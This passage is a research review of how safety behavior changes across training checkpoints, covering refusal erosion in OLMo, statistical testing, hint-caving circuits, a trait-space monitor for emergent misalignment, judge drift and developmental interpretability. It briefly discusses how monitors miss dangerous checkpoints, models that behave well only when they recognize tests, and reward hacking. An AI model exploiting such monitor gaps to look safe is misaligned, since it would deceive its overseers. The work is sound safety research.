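*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers. Each checkpoint answered 436 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, once each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. OLMo's developers had trained two main branches from one base model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons before answering.

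| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Five checkpoints with RL only | 10.3% to 55.7% | 13.9% to 59.3% |

SFT eliminated most unsafe answers in both branches, and DPO brought some back. On AILuminate, the rate of unsafe answers rose under DPO by 4.1 points for Instruct and 4.4 for Think, with 95% margins of about 2 and 3 points. Each rise on SORRY-Bench is small enough to be due to chance.

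The final Instruct checkpoint gave unsafe answers on AILuminate about twice as often as the SFT checkpoint. The gap on SORRY-Bench (3.9% versus 3.0%) means little, because a second run of the SFT checkpoint with the same settings also gave 3.9%. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench answers were identical in the two SFT runs, even though the model always chose its most likely token, which should produce the same answers every time.

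Later training stages can erode refusal because they reward other things, such as answers that people prefer or correct solutions to problems. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, models that had gained safety through DPO lost some of it during later SFT on other data. *SafeBranch* (2026) trained agents to act in simulated physical environments and found the best checkpoint at step 30 with one training method and step 90 with another. Further training reduced the agents' success at their tasks. The study used 32 test tasks and one run per method, so the exact steps may be partly due to chance.

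Latif and colleagues did not test the OLMo checkpoints on harmless prompts, so the SFT checkpoint may simply have refused more prompts of every kind. The model that Bhalla and colleagues audited did this before DPO.

Released checkpoints cannot show what caused a change, because each stage changes the data, the training method and the amount of training together. The Think branch ended 5.6 points less safe than the Instruct branch on AILuminate, but the branches differed in their data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause. The choice of RL tasks also matters a lot. Among the five checkpoints that went straight from the base model to RL, 10.3% of SORRY-Bench answers were unsafe after RL on instruction following and 55.7% after RL on general tasks, which is worse than the base model. To isolate a cause, a developer has to train two copies of the same checkpoint and change only one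 thing between the runs.

### A schedule for testing

Safety can change within a few steps of new training, as it did when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples. Checkpoints should therefore be closest together just after each change of stage or data:

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Before a new stage or dataset | The full crossed test |
| After 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps, then at wider intervals | A small crossed test, plus inexpensive internal measures such as probes or estimates of the solution's complexity |
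| When a small test shows a change | The full crossed test on that checkpoint and its neighbors, with new prompts |
| At the end of the stage | The full crossed test, tests far from the training data, and tests for dependence on being observed or rewarded |

The prompts, chat template, sampling settings, length limit and judge should be the same at every checkpoint. When Latif and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% without any change in the weights, so a change of settings between checkpoints could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

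One answer per prompt is often too few to compare checkpoints reliably. In a second experiment, Latif and colleagues trained a reasoning model to be safer and compared the trained versions with the original. The version trained with a standard RL method was 3 points less safe than the original in one test run and 5.5 points safer in another. They then sampled eight answers per prompt and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

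For a rate p measured on n prompts, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works even when p is close to 0 or 1. A checkpoint that refuses 15 of 16 harmful prompts has an interval from 72% to 99%, which is too wide to distinguish it from most others. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose safety test they enlarged from 16 prompts to 218 for this reason. The final model refused 97.2% of the 218, with an interval from 94.1% to 98.7%.

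When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, the evaluator should compare them prompt by prompt. OLMo's Instruct branch gave 13 unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench after SFT and 23 after DPO. If that increase came from ten prompts becoming unsafe and none becoming safe, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time. If 20 became unsafe and ten became safe, the increase would be the same, but the probability would be 10%. McNemar's test calculates these probabilities by treating each prompt whose answer changed between safe and unsafe as a coin toss.

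Frequent testing produces false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied a standard test at the 5% level after every new score in streams of scores where nothing changed, and the test raised an alarm in 75% of those streams. An evaluator who plans to compare many checkpoints can divide the 5% by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction) or confirm each apparent change on new prompts.

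### How a harmless dataset can activate a cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one kind of cue through several stages of training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, or an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the hint but picks the hinted option with it.

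Much of the mechanism behind caving to a hint existed before post-training. In three of five models, eight attention heads accounted for most of the caving. When the researchers reset those heads' outputs to their values on the prompt without the hint, 69% to 92% of the changed answers returned to the correct option. Resetting random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. Copying the base model's weights for the main heads into the post-trained model hardly changed its caving, so post-training had not built the behavior into those weights.

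In chat format, however, most base models seemed not to cave, because they could hardly answer questions in that format and so had few correct answers to abandon. For example, on questions that both versions of Gemma-2-9B answered correctly without a hint, the base model caved 2% of the time in chat format and the post-trained model 37%. In plain text, the rates were 71% and 25%. An evaluator who tested both only in chat format would wrongly conclude that post-training had taught the model to cave.

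A little ordinary training is enough to make a base model give in to hints in chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for 50 steps on about 200 generic assistant examples that contained no hints. They then tested the resulting models on questions where the released Llama assistant gives in to the hint. These models picked the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained with SFT on 939,000 examples. They also answered fewer questions correctly without a hint, which may have made them more likely to follow one. But on a separate set of questions chosen in advance, the hint had about the same effect on both kinds of model. Training can therefore increase the influence of hints even when the data contain none, and an audit of those 200 examples would have found no hints to remove.

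RL then strengthened the effect. The researchers measured susceptibility, which is how much the hint raises the probability of the hinted option, in two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Susceptibility rose from the checkpoint after DPO to the one after RL in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights barely changed during RL.

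A behavior can improve or worsen between checkpoints depending on whether the model can reason before answering. When Tulu 3 had to answer arithmetic problems immediately, it caved 79% of the time after DPO and 90% after RL. When it could reason first, the rate fell from 19% to 1%. Evaluators should test every answering mode that users will have.

### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the change inside the model that made RL checkpoints more susceptible. They tested attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on the positions before it. For Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the procedure was:

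1. Choose questions that both the DPO checkpoint and the RL checkpoint answer correctly without a hint. Measure each checkpoint's susceptibility to a suggested answer, S_DPO and S_RL.
2. Run the same prompts through both checkpoints and record their attention patterns in six middle layers.
3. Run the DPO checkpoint again with the RL checkpoint's patterns in those six layers. All other computation uses the DPO checkpoint's own weights.
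4. Measure the new susceptibility, S_swap, and calculate the share of the gap that the swap closed, M = (S_swap − S_DPO)/(S_RL − S_DPO).
5. Do the same in reverse, giving the RL checkpoint the DPO checkpoint's patterns and measuring how far its susceptibility falls toward S_DPO.
6. Repeat the swaps in randomly chosen layers as a control.

For example, if susceptibility is 0.40 after DPO, 0.46 after RL and 0.44 after the swap, then M = 0.04/0.06, or 67%. The measured M was 72% and 73% for Tulu in the two directions, and 61% and 62% for OLMo. The models still answered the questions correctly without hints, so the swap had not simply damaged them. Most of the increase in susceptibility therefore seems to come from a change in which parts of the text these layers draw on.

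In Tulu, two random sets of layers used as controls moved 63% to 74% of the gap, which violated a rule the researchers had set in advance. Both sets included layer 17, which contains another important head for caving. In a second round, the researchers excluded that layer, the six middle layers and the layers with the other main heads. None of the 20 new random sets for each model moved as much as 30% of the gap. However, the researchers had discovered layer 17's role using the same questions, and they had only 57 for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. The heads behind caving also played only a modest part when models answered in their own words.

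An evaluator could try the same procedure on refusal, using the cue effect from a crossed test in place of susceptibility. Reducing attention to a cue is not a good remedy, though, because the model needs to distinguish good hints from bad ones. Cutting Gemma-2-2B's attention to the hint to a tenth removed 75% of the added caving, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct hints.

### Equal scores, unequal durability

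Two checkpoints with the same scores can respond differently to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an early OLMo 2 checkpoint with 1 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens from a different source, an amount equal to about 1% of the text the model had already trained on. One copy trained on general web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data.

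After SFT, the web and safety branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, averaged over three benchmarks and three runs. RL on finding greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety, also reduced refusals more in the web branch (16.9 points) than in the safety branch (6.1), although both learned the task equally well.

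The safety text had to come last. DPO reduced refusals of XSTest's harmful prompts by 50.7 points in a copy trained on safety text and then web text, compared with 34.8 points in a copy trained in the opposite order. The benefit of the safety text also shrank from 8 or 9 points, depending on the set of prompts, to about 0.5 when the researchers started from a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. The same amount of safety text would therefore probably matter little in a fully pretrained model.

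The safety branch also refused more of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, and a harm classifier found little difference between the two branches' answers. The researchers conclude that the safety branch kept a broad tendency to refuse, so the refusals that survived are not evidence of better judgment. An evaluator choosing between two checkpoints with equal scores can give a copy of each the same short round of ordinary training, repeat the crossed test, and choose the checkpoint whose copy keeps its harm effect.

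### Monitoring traits during fine-tuning

Running behavioral tests on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so developers need a less compute-intensive way to decide when to test. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents one for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations.

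The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers ran the original model on 30 questions under five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1, gives the trait's direction d. Every 10 training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and calculated its movement along each direction,

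Δs = (h_k − h_0) · d,

where h_k is the average activation at checkpoint k and h_0 is the average before fine-tuning. They divided each result by the length of h_0, which left seven numbers per checkpoint. A random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, learned to predict from these numbers how many of the model's answers a judge would find misaligned. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%.

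The researchers calibrated the monitor separately for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four fine-tuning datasets, and tested it on three new datasets. Of the 468 new checkpoints, 217 exceeded the 6% limit in behavioral tests. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised five false alarms on the other 251 (2.0%). Its AUC was 0.989. A monitor based on training loss missed 47%, and one based on seven unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, missed 37%. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they provide far fewer than 468 independent tests.

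The monitor distinguished dangerous changes in the model from harmless ones. A further experiment trained models on the same prompts about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or harmless answers. Harmless training also moved the activations considerably, but the monitor falsely flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Among 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change in behavior in 16, earlier in four and later in four. It is therefore most useful for deciding when to run the full tests.

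The calibration did not transfer well to other kinds of training. The original runs trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers fine-tuned whole models instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% afterward. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. Because the monitor was trained on the results of behavioral tests, it misses what they miss. A model that behaved well only because it recognized those tests would be labeled safe in the calibration data.

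The weights also carry a signal, but a weaker one. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) measured a trace of harmful training at five points in each of six runs. Both the trace and the rate of harmful answers rose over training, but the median within-run correlation between them was only about 0.4.

### When the judge changes

A safety score can also change because the judge model changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three judge models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each. An evaluator can correct a uniform shift by calibration, but must rescore everything if the new judge ranks items differently. An evaluator should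 reject a judge that barely distinguishes between items. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judgments on a fixed set of items to find out which problem a new judge has.

Li monitors a judge with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The judge regularly rescores some of them, and because the answers never change, only a change in the judge can shift their scores. The method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs. Saving every checkpoint's answers also helps, because one judge can then score them all at the end. *AdaGuard* (2026) compares new RL checkpoints with old SFT scores that its current evaluator did not produce, so it treats the comparison as descriptive only.

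Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the model's answers change, and *PromptOps* (2026) also counts this as judge drift. If DPO replaces short refusals with polite explanations, a judge that relies on the words "I can't" will count fewer refusals even if the model declines just as often. Testing the judge on a fixed set of old answers cannot reveal this error, so people should also label a new sample of answers from each stage.

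Missing data can distort a comparison too. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, whatever the answer. Eight earlier reports from their project had not mentioned the missing scores. The tested model may also fail to finish its answers. In Latif and colleagues' study, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, completed answers to only 63.8% of AILuminate prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%.

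### Training metrics and prompt formats that mislead

Training metrics can look perfect while behavior stays the same. Menezes and colleagues trained an earlier version of their model with DPO on pairs consisting of a refusal and a harmful answer. Training accuracy reached about 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts.

The formula for the DPO margin explains how this can happen. For a refusal y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻, the margin is

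β {ln [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − ln [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]},

where π is the current model and π₀ is the starting model. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. A positive margin means only that the refusal has gained probability relative to the harmful answer, which may still be much more likely. With β = 0.1, the reported margin of 1.03 corresponds to a gain by a factor of e^10.3, or about 30,000. If the refusal was a million times less likely at the start, it would still be about 30 times less likely.

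SFT on refusals worked where DPO had failed, but an early version refused half of 34 harmless prompts along with all 16 harmful ones.

A checkpoint may also be unable to follow the test's format. Before its safety training, the Brazilian model failed to follow questions in any chat template it had not been trained on. When Menezes and colleagues asked about photosynthesis in one such template, the model described a photograph. A judge can easily score such output as safe. When Latif and colleagues raised the randomness of OLMo's sampling until its output broke down, SORRY-Bench's judge recorded no compliance with harmful requests. Harmless questions in the same format can reveal the problem, and the evaluator can then repeat the test in a format the model can follow.

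## Using developmental interpretability to detect a change of solution

Training can replace a shortcut with a mechanism that tracks harm, or the reverse, while the model keeps refusing the same test prompts. Behavioral tests repeated during training show such a change only for cues the evaluator thought to vary, and a probe shows it only for a distinction the evaluator has labeled. Researchers in developmental interpretability study how mechanisms inside a network form and replace one another during training, and they look for such changes in the weights and activations of saved checkpoints. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares this work to embryology and the study of a finished model to anatomy.

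### Grokking

The clearest example of such a replacement is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that covers new ones. Researchers often demonstrate it with modular arithmetic, for instance by training a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 52 and give the remainder after division by 53. The network trains on some of the 2,809 possible pairs. It soon answers all the training pairs correctly but does poorly on the rest. Training accuracy then stays the same for a long time before accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rises.

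Researchers who analyzed the internals of such networks found that the final solution adds numbers using trigonometric identities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how this mechanism grew gradually during the plateau, while the network still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped once the general mechanism dominated and training removed the memorizing parts. An internal measure could therefore have revealed the change before the behavior did, but the researchers could define that measure only after they had worked out the finished mechanism.

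A held-out test exposes the memorizing network but not a safety shortcut like the phrase rule, so an internal sign of change would be more useful for such shortcuts than for memorization.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the effective complexity of the solution that training has reached. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can compute the same function. λ is a candidate sign of a change of solution, and using it requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

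Start from the trained weights w* and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Let vol(ε) be the volume they fill. When ε is very small, halving it shrinks this volume by a factor of about 2^λ, so

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2)/vol(ε)] as ε → 0.

If a network has one weight and its loss is w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, and λ is ½. Each additional weight that affects the loss in the same way adds ½ to λ, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. Weights can also affect the loss jointly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a loss a²b², which depends on two weights but still has a λ of ½. A low λ means many changes to the weights barely change the loss.

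Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from w*, they run gradient descent with added random noise and a pull back toward w*. This draws weights w with probability proportional to

exp{−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²},

where n is the number of training examples, Lₙ is the average loss on them, γ is the strength of the pull, and β is a constant, often 1/ln n. The estimate is

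λ̂ = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)].

With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700, so if the sampled weights have an average loss 0.01 higher than the trained weights, λ̂ is about 87. The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's settings, so an evaluator should keep them the same at every checkpoint.

### When the data favor a shortcut

In Bayesian learning, the data favor the solution with the lower free energy, which is approximately nL + λ ln n for a solution with loss L. A shortcut with a higher loss can therefore beat a general solution if it is simple enough. It wins when

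n (L_shortcut − L_general) < (λ_general − λ_shortcut) ln n.

Suppose the shortcut's loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 20:

| Training examples | Cost of the extra loss | Saving in complexity | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | about 230 | Shortcut |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 276 | General |

The penalty from the extra loss overtakes the saving at about 250,000 examples, because the penalty grows in proportion to n while the saving grows only with log n.

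The kind of data matters as well as the amount. The shortcut's extra loss of 0.001 could come from doing 1 nat worse on one example in a thousand. If a developer raised the share of such exceptions to one in a hundred, the general solution would be preferred at 100,000 examples, because its advantage in total loss (1,000 nats) would exceed its extra complexity penalty (230 nats). But if the data contain no exceptions, the two losses are equal and the simpler solution is preferred, and more data of the same kind would strengthen that preference.

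In grokking, the general solution is the simpler one, because a rule for addition constrains the weights less than a long list of memorized answers does, so λ falls as the network improves. But in the worked example, λ rises by 20 when the general solution takes over. A low λ therefore does not by itself mean a good solution, and Levine points out that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut. An evaluator can use a change in λ as a sign that the solution may have changed, but needs other tests to determine whether it changed for the better.

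### What the coefficient did during grokking

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured λ while networks learned addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. After training accuracy had leveled off, the average λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed. They estimated λ from the training pairs alone, so it carried information about generalization that training accuracy did not.

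A simpler measure, the total curvature of the loss around the trained weights, rose and fell along with λ during the transition. Once accuracy had leveled off on both sets of pairs, the curvature rose again while λ kept falling. Curvature can therefore help detect this kind of transition, but it does not measure the same thing as λ.

The evidence that λ falls comes from the experiment rather than from the researchers' formulas. For a network of this size, with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a λ of at most 27,136 for the memorizing stage and 80,896 for the final stage, which would be a rise. The two values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the input layer as frozen, and the researchers describe the second as a reference value that a trained network's λ may fall below.

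Cullen and colleagues also found that the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width learned to generalize. An evaluator should therefore compare λ between checkpoints of one run, not between models of different sizes. They also warn that n in the free energy counts training examples, not training steps, so the formula does not predict when a switch will happen during a run.

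### Two rules with the same training loss

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed. The proper rule checks that the brackets nest, while a shortcut checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both rules fit the training data equally well because it left out every string on which they disagree, such as "))((". Wang and Murfet tested the models on these omitted strings, where a model that checks nesting scores near 1 and a model that only counts scores near 0.

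The researchers wanted to control which rule a model learned without ever showing it a string on which the rules disagree. They used susceptibilities, which measure how a property of the solution responds to a small change in the training data. If φ is that property, ⟨φ⟩ is its average over sampled weights, and h is the size of the change in the data, then

χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h at h = 0.

Here φ is the amount by which a set of weights exceeds the trained weights' loss, so χ shows how the solution's complexity would change. No retraining is necessary, because the same sampling that gives λ also gives

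χₓ = −Cov[φ, ℓₓ(w) − L(w)],

where ℓₓ is the loss on example x and L is the average loss. If χₓ is positive, adding more examples like x would make the solution more complex.

Wang and Murfet used 30 models to look for strings whose susceptibility differed greatly between the nesting rule and the counting rule. "Almost nested" strings have correct nesting followed by two surplus closing brackets, and adding more of them to the training data should raise the complexity of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two surplus brackets of either kind and a different arrangement, and adding more of them should raise the complexity of the counting rule. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

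| Training data | Mean accuracy on strings where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The first change worked as predicted. The "almost nested" strings raised λ for models that checked nesting and hardly changed it for models that counted, and all 100 new models learned to count. The second change also worked, but for a different reason than the researchers intended. The "almost equal" strings lowered λ for both kinds of model, but by more for those that checked nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the method's linear approximation may not hold for changes this large.

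Both rules reject every added string, so the new examples gave a model no evidence about which rule was right. The experiment shows this effect only for brackets, but a developer who adds difficult harmful prompts to safety data may also move a model toward a shortcut if the shortcut already handles those prompts correctly. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal the shift.

Wang and Murfet call this use of susceptibilities "patterning". They also tried it on a language model with 3 million parameters, to control the formation of induction heads. These are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Giving the tokens most closely tied to these heads zero weight in the loss almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, while doubling or quadrupling the tokens' normal weight made the heads form sooner.

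### An agent that learned the shortcut first

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* uses an agent whose shortcut resembles the one in the earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. Training usually went through three phases:

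1. The mouse moves up or left at random, whatever it sees.
2. It heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when that is on a shortest path.
3. It heads for the cheese wherever the cheese is.

The coefficient jumped at each transition and was higher in later phases. This is the opposite of grokking, because the corner-seeking shortcut is simpler than the general policy that replaced it. The researchers used regret instead of loss, where regret is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own.

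In the first phase, the mouse behaved the same way in every state, but the susceptibilities already differed between starting positions where it could reach the cheese and those where it could not. This difference may reveal less about the network than it seems to, because a small change in the weights affects reward mainly where the policy can earn some.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. Among the positions from which the mouse could not yet earn reward, one group already had unusually large susceptibilities. In these positions, the cheese was beside the corner along one wall and the mouse started along the other. The researchers removed them from training and counted how many runs reached the third phase:

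| Training positions | By checkpoint 5,000 | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without the flagged group | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Without a mirror-image group | 37.0% | 89.0% |

A measurement taken while the mouse was still moving blindly had therefore identified examples that later helped it abandon the shortcut.

The network also kept changing during the third phase, even though its policy stayed almost the same. The spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold on average, and λ fell steadily. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a gradual simplification, in which separate ways of handling different positions merge into one.

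Other measurements complicate that interpretation. Among agents trained only with the cheese at random positions, one or two directions to the cheese were distinct in the susceptibilities of 80 of 101 agents early in the third phase, but of only 2 of 97 at the end. Yet the agents remained harder to steer away from the cheese when it lay in those directions, so some of the difference between directions had survived in a form that did not show up in the susceptibilities.

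It is also unclear whether a final checkpoint keeps traces of an earlier shortcut. With slightly different settings, 79 agents passed through the corner-seeking phase and 25 skipped it. The two groups' susceptibilities differed at the end of training (p = 0.00016), but the agents that skipped the phase had spent longer in the final one. When the researchers compared all agents 6,000 steps after each entered the final phase, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.15).

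### Following features with crosscoders

A change in λ does not show what changed. Crosscoders can help with that, because they find features that several checkpoints share. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several checkpoints at once and describes them with one common list of features. For checkpoints c with activations x_c, it computes

f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c x_c + b_enc), and then x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c for each checkpoint.

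The first step produces the shared feature values f, and the second uses them to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations. Separate autoencoders would produce separate lists of features, with no reliable way to match one list to another.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three language models with about 1 billion parameters each. To find out which features mattered at each stage, they estimated how much the model's preference for a correct verb form would weaken if they removed a feature. They then divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints. These are some of the resulting shares for Pythia, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of pretraining:

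| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, and then stayed level. The features behind it continued to change, as detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular word pieces. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have missed this later change.

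Early in training, BLOOM, a multilingual model, often had separate features for the same function in different languages, and it later consolidated more of them into shared features. The most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped considerably more after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features.

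This is the closest example here of a language model changing its solution while its behavior stays the same, but it is not proof. The shares describe individual features and cannot show that one complete algorithm replaced another. Bayazit and colleagues also named the features by reading the texts that activated them most, which is partly subjective, and estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature and measuring the result. The method is practical at this size, with training taking roughly 6 hours on one data-center GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three, but the researchers expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters.

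An evaluator could take two checkpoints from safety training and measure each feature's effect on refusal instead of grammar. If features for trigger phrases accounted for a smaller share of the effect at the later checkpoint, and features for the consequences of a request accounted for a larger one, refusal would probably have come to depend less on the phrases. A crossed test at both checkpoints could confirm this.

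### Objections from scale and theory

Large models may switch solutions gradually. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have observed grokking almost exclusively in closed domains such as arithmetic, and nobody has shown that its quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining, which differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Even a sharp change in accuracy can come from many attention heads that each change gradually. A safety-trained model might track harm on common topics while it still relies on cues for rare ones, and its reliance on cues might decline slowly over thousands of steps.

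The theory is also exact only for Bayesian learning, not for gradient descent, which is how developers train networks. Wang and Murfet treat the match between the two as a hypothesis, for which their own experiments provide some support. Their original 100 models give a reason for caution, because some learned to count and others to check nesting from the same training distribution. A Bayesian learner with plenty of data would almost always arrive at the simpler rule, unless the two rules were nearly equal in complexity. The starting weights and the order of the examples evidently matter too, and the free energy formula leaves both out.

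False alarms are also likely. The survey describes cases in which an algorithm stays the same while the components that carry it out change, and features can drift after their meaning has settled. In the gridworld, λ fell throughout the final phase while the policy hardly changed, so an alarm that responded to every movement of λ would go off constantly.

Researchers could also miss a real change. The coefficient of a whole language model reflects everything the model does, so a change in how it decides to refuse could be too small to notice. Researchers can restrict λ to one attention head or one kind of text. In a two-layer transformer, this separated heads with different roles and revealed a circuit nobody had described before. But these restricted versions take a lot of computation, and researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models. Researchers have applied susceptibilities to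 larger models, and Levine notes that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with over a billion parameters.

Most of the evidence is also retrospective. Researchers usually find a jump in λ after training and match it to an event they already know about. The survey reports that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

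A simpler comparison can supplement these measures. The evaluator averages the weights of two checkpoints in different proportions and measures the loss of each average. If the loss rises well above that of either checkpoint, the two probably use different mechanisms, though they may differ even if it does not.

### How much of this applies to safety training

The experiments above cover arithmetic, brackets, a gridworld, repeated text and grammar. None applies λ, susceptibilities or crosscoders to refusal or honesty training, so they do not show that these methods can detect when a model stops relying on a safety cue.

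Elliott and colleagues propose extending their analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores a language model's answers. Preference datasets are small compared with pretraining data, and the free energy favors simple solutions most when data is limited. They suggest that this could explain why reward models come to rely on features such as length and list formatting. They have not tested the idea. Each sample would require the model to generate and score new answers, which takes far more compute than calculating the loss on existing text. An informal attempt to reshape the gridworld agent's training by patterning gave no clear result.

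Other kinds of internal monitoring have been used in settings closer to safety training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study that predicted reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82 from measures such as the reward model's uncertainty and the policy's drift. It also cites work in which internal features sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioral tests did, whereas the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues rarely gave advance warning. These methods track particular warning signs but do not test whether one solution has replaced another.

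A small experiment could directly test λ on a safety cue. A researcher would train a model to refuse harmful prompts that nearly all contain one phrase, then add exceptions partway through until crossed tests show that refusal depends on harm rather than the phrase. A control copy would train on the same amount of additional data without exceptions. A second researcher, who had not seen the behavioral results, would then estimate λ and the susceptibilities at every checkpoint and use them to judge which copy changed its solution and when.
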